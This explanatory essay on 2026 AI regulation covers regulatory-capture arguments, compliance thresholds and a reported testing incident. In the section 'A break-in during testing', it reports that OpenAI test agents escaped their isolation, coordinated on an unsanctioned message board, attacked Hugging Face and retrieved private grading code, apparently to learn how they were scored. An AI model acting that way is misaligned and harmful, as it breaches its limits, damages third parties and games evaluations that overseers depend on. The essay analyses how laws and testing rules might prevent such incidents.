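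In September, after Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for a slowdown, Sacks told them to go ahead without asking for permission. In his post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that the two companies have a duopoly at the frontier, that product liability and customers already punish companies for unreliable models, and that demanding a new regulatory system as a condition of slowing down would be "another bid for regulatory capture".

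Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years. It argues that audits are a fixed cost that large companies can easily afford but start-ups cannot. It also points out that investors in Anthropic have funded groups that campaign for AI regulation, and doubts that METR, the evaluator Amodei recommended, is independent.

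Sacks is right that each company could slow down alone, as Anthropic then did. His argument is weaker for a joint slowdown. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence would be for the companies to agree not to build it, but he also told them to stop asking for antitrust relief. Antitrust law exists to prevent the sort of agreement in which two leading competitors hold back their products. A statute could impose the same restraint on both without a private agreement.

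Anthropic's policy includes a promise to delay if the company has a clear lead. That promise would not apply in the close duopoly Sacks describes, because neither company would have a clear lead.

The strength of the argument about fixed costs depends on where the law sets its thresholds. According to Baker Botts, the framework on which Anthropic based its draft would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a start-up below both thresholds would pay nothing, a company with $50 billion in revenue would pay 0.1% of its revenue, and a company that had just reached $500 million would pay 10%. The burden would be heaviest for growing challengers, so phasing in the duties would address much of the objection, though not the concern about who does the evaluating.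 Anthropic's policy bars a reviewing organization from having a financial interest in the company, but it isn't clear whether this excludes an organization whose donors have one.

A request for regulation is weak evidence of capture, because the race models predict that companies will want common rules even if they only want to avoid a disaster. The specific rules a company requests are better evidence. A company seeking protection from competitors would probably favor expensive licenses and rules that are hard for newcomers to meet, while one seeking protection from regulators would probably favor a high threshold for government action and a ban on stricter state laws. Anthropic's draft partly fits the second pattern, because the government would need a judge's approval and the bill would override some state laws. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz reports that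 Amodei opposes broad federal preemption and presents his five elements as a minimum.

Companies also lobby against regulation. Hindustan Times reports that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX raised concerns with Trump about a plan for an industry-funded regulator, and that the plan stalled.

### A break-in during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Agents in the test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI then disclosed that the agent ran on OpenAI models, including an unreleased one. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn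 how OpenAI scored the test.

A rule that limited only public release would have missed this. The attack took place during an internal evaluation, which is the kind of work a developer does to find out whether a model is safe to release. Here is how some of the laws and proposals would have applied:

| Rule | Would it have covered the break-in? |
|---|---|
| SB 53's duty to report critical incidents | Doubtful, because most of its definitions require death, injury or a catastrophe |
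| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not, because it excludes structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others |
| American AI Security Act | Not in time, because the review takes place before release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Possibly, because developers of some advanced models would need authorization before building them |
| Amodei's plan | Partly, because it includes risk assessments of internal models and evaluators inside the company |

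Representative Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill might not cover the incident that helped prompt it. OpenAI's compliance document has a similar gap. Under it, OpenAI puts externally deployed models through its process for assessing serious risks, but does so for internal models only "in some cases", where the concern is that a model may get around human oversight.

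A law could close this gap by defining deployment to include running a model inside the company. But if that definition also covered tests, a developer might have to prove a model safe before running the tests that would show whether it was. A better rule would regulate the conditions of testing, for example by requiring that computers used to test attacks have no route to the internet and that someone outside the team check the isolation. Developers would still be free to decide what to test. Without such a rule, a law that requires more testing for dangerous abilities could lead to more accidents of this kind.

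The break-in also shows how much outsiders depend on luck to learn about internal failures. The agents attacked another company, which noticed and spoke up. OpenAI says five of the agents also ran commands on its own research computers and retrieved private grading code, and only OpenAI would have known if the agents had stopped there.

We can't tell from one incident how often tests go wrong or whether a particular law would make them safer. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that since July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all described models under test taking actions that their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Such incidents may have become more common, or companies may have become more willing to report them after the publicity in July. There is also no good comparison group, because all four companies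 are based in California and have been subject to SB 53 since January. A better study would compare the number of incidents before and after a new rule on isolation, as counted by evaluators whose access stayed the same.

On November 16, California sued OpenAI without waiting for new legislation, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case tests liability as an alternative to a limit set in advance. OpenAI can pay for the harm from a break-in of this size, but it could not cover the harm from a catastrophe. A victory for the state would give every developer a reason to isolate its tests more carefully. But unless the court also specified what counts as adequate isolation, developers would have to guess, and the next state to sue might set a different standard.
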